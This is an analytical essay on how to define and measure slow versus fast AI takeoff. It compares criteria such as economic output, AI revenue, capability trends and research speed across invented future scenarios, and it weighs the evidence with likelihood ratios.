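The opposing commenter thought annual revenue of $1 trillion to $3 trillion, still rising strongly, would be fairly strong evidence of transformative AI, because all the world's knowledge work costs only about $35 trillion a year. His argument didn't depend on growth continuing forever. The sceptic offered to bet that Anthropic's run rate would be below $125 billion at the end of 2026. The reported run rate for July was $65 billion, so it would have to nearly double in five months for him to lose. But such a bet can't show whether takeoff is slow or fast, because both camps expect AI to become extremely valuable.

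In *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, the commentator daveshap instead applies the test to AI's autonomy and looks for super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. By that standard, someone could cite METR's shorter doubling times since 2024 as a sign of fast takeoff even while the output criterion remained undecided.

Claims about research speed are more careful. According to a 2026 statement quoted by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, but it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". *AI 2027* can't fully check its own forecast of this speed-up either. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, a co-author explains that the speed-up is an educated guess, and that its score of only 17 per cent mostly reflects the group's revised estimate for early 2025.

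In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes measuring how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, each calendar year will bring once AI can do all of scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view, batteries, materials and spacecraft improve little while AI is improving its own software, then make centuries of progress within months. On the slow view, AI must also automate the factories its chips depend on, so physical changes come earlier and the whole process takes years. Cotra says many people who aren't worried about catastrophe expect no takeoff because they think automated science will raise the pace only modestly.

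Cotra suspects that some people who appear to agree about when AGI will arrive differ in this way. Those who expect it within a year or two often have a weaker definition in mind, which makes the time from AGI to superintelligence look longer than under a stricter one. Weakening the definition can therefore turn a forecast of fast takeoff into one of slow takeoff, even if the forecaster still expects the same events.

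Some gradualists care less about the shape of any progress curve than about whether there will be warning of danger. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agrees that he is assuming clear signs of danger would come before it was too late. A smooth benchmark record supports this assumption only if people would recognise those signs.

### Three invented futures and the actual record

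We can compare the five criteria directly by applying them all to the same events. In each of these invented futures, we optimistically assume that outsiders can date every milestone exactly.

In the first, capability rises without a jump but economic effects come late. AI doubles the speed of AI research at the start of 2028, the automated coder arrives at the start of 2029, and superintelligence arrives in July 2031. AI revenue is only $2 trillion by then. World output grows by 3 per cent a year until the end of 2031 and doubles during 2032.

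In the second scenario, many limited products change the economy early. World output grows by 10, 20, 25 and 30 per cent in the four years from 2028, and AI revenue passes $10 trillion in late 2030. AI does not double research speed until the start of 2032. The automated coder arrives a year later, and superintelligence a year after that. The first year in which world output doubles is 2034.

The third future looks ordinary until January 2030, when a company releases a model three years ahead of the trend. The model is good enough to be the automated coder, and superintelligence follows in March. AI revenue is about $1 trillion at that point, and output doubles during 2031 after decades of ordinary growth.

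Each cell for an invented future gives a verdict and the date at which people could know it.

| | World output | AI revenue | Capability trend | Milestones | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or continuous if | a four-year doubling ends before a one-year doubling begins | it passes $10 trillion before superintelligence | no new ECI record is over six months ahead of trend | automated coder to superintelligence takes at least two years | AI doubles it at least a year before superintelligence |
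| Smooth capability, late economic effect | fast, early 2033 | fast, July 2031 | continuous, July 2031 | slow, January 2031 | slow, January 2029 |
| Early economic effect | slow, early 2032 | slow, late 2030 | continuous, January 2034 | fast, January 2034 | slow, January 2033 |
| Sudden capability jump | fast, early 2032 | fast, March 2030 | discontinuous, January 2030 | fast, March 2030 | fast, March 2030 |
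| Actual record to late 2026 | not yet decidable | not yet decidable | met so far | not yet decidable | not yet decidable |

The criteria agree only about the third future. In the first, Barnett's claim that takeoff is continuous holds, but Christiano's forecast of an early economic effect fails. People who judge takeoff by research speed could say it was slow throughout the two and a half years before superintelligence. Those who wait for the output figures would say the opposite in 2033. In the second future, someone who forecast a slow takeoff by output and someone who forecast a one-year takeoff from automated coder to superintelligence would both be right.

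The criteria also differ in when forecasts can be confirmed. Under the capability-trend criterion, a single model can break the trend, and the world would know within weeks, but nobody can confirm that there was no break until takeoff is over. Under the milestone criterion, people can call the takeoff slow as soon as two years have passed without superintelligence, but they can call it fast only once superintelligence exists, when it is too late to prepare.

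So far, output has not doubled within four years or within one, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about 1.4 per cent of $10 trillion. Timing under the milestone criterion starts with an automated coder, which no company is known to have. METR's central estimate is that AI has slightly less than doubled research speed at Anthropic, and even a confirmed doubling would leave that criterion undecided for another year. On the ECI, no new record has been six months ahead of the trend, although the trend itself became steeper in 2024. Anyone who says in late 2026 that events have confirmed gradual takeoff must therefore be relying on the capability trend or on a criterion outside the table, and no column in the table yet supports a claim that they have confirmed fast takeoff.

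### How much smooth progress is worth

Suppose that smooth benchmark progress up to now had a probability of 0.9 on the slow view and 0.7 on the fast view. Then

likelihood ratio = 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.3

in favour of slow takeoff. Someone who began with even odds should now give slow takeoff 56 per cent. Starting from Christiano's original 70 per cent, the same evidence leads to 75, and starting from the 30 per cent that Kokotajlo gave soft takeoff, it leads to about 36. Both men could call the record encouraging for gradualists and still disagree almost as much as before.

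A sharp jump would have been stronger evidence, because it had a probability of 0.1 on the slow view and 0.3 on the fast one, a ratio of three to one in favour of fast takeoff. It would take four independent observations of smooth progress to raise someone's credence in slow takeoff from 30 per cent to above 50. Four years of smooth progress on the ECI don't count as four independent observations, since whatever makes progress smooth in one year probably makes it smooth in the next. Results from four benchmarks that test the same models aren't independent either.

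The figure of 0.7 is disputable. In Planned Obsolescence's version of the fast view, AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029, and only physical technology would appear to leap. Smooth benchmarks would then be about as likely on the fast view as on the slow one, and the ratio would be close to 1. Someone who had expected a single insight to turn weak systems into superhuman ones might have given smooth progress a probability of only 0.3, which would make the ratio 3. It can also be hard to tell whether a forecast about capability has failed, as Cotra's record for 2026 shows. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she describes deciding that AI had clearly refuted her forecast that it could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

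Revenue raises the same difficulty. In a comment apparently written by him around 2023, Christiano suggested treating the fast view as a guess about how much general AI systems would earn each year before explosive growth, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10 million to $10 trillion. On the slow view, revenue was certain to pass through the whole range. He estimated revenue for 2023 at about $1 billion. The fast view gave a one-third chance that explosive growth would begin before revenue reached that level, so reaching it without explosive growth favoured slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. At $100 billion the factor would be 3, and at the $135 billion reported for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 it is 3.2.

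A researcher who expected a fast takeoff rejected this distribution. He said his belief in fast takeoff implied nothing about chatbot sales, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. He also thought it had always been obvious that AI short of human level could earn $1 billion a year, since translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry. If the fast view's range starts at $1 billion, the factor at $135 billion falls from 3.2 to 2.1. If all of the fast view's probability lies between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the factor is exactly 1, and present revenue is not evidence for either view.

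Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed already includes a claim about AI revenue, because if ordinary AI transforms the world before AGI arrives, takeoff is slow. A forecaster can assign all of the fast view's probability to AI revenue above $1 trillion, but then has to explain why AI could earn $1 trillion before takeoff and not $10 trillion.
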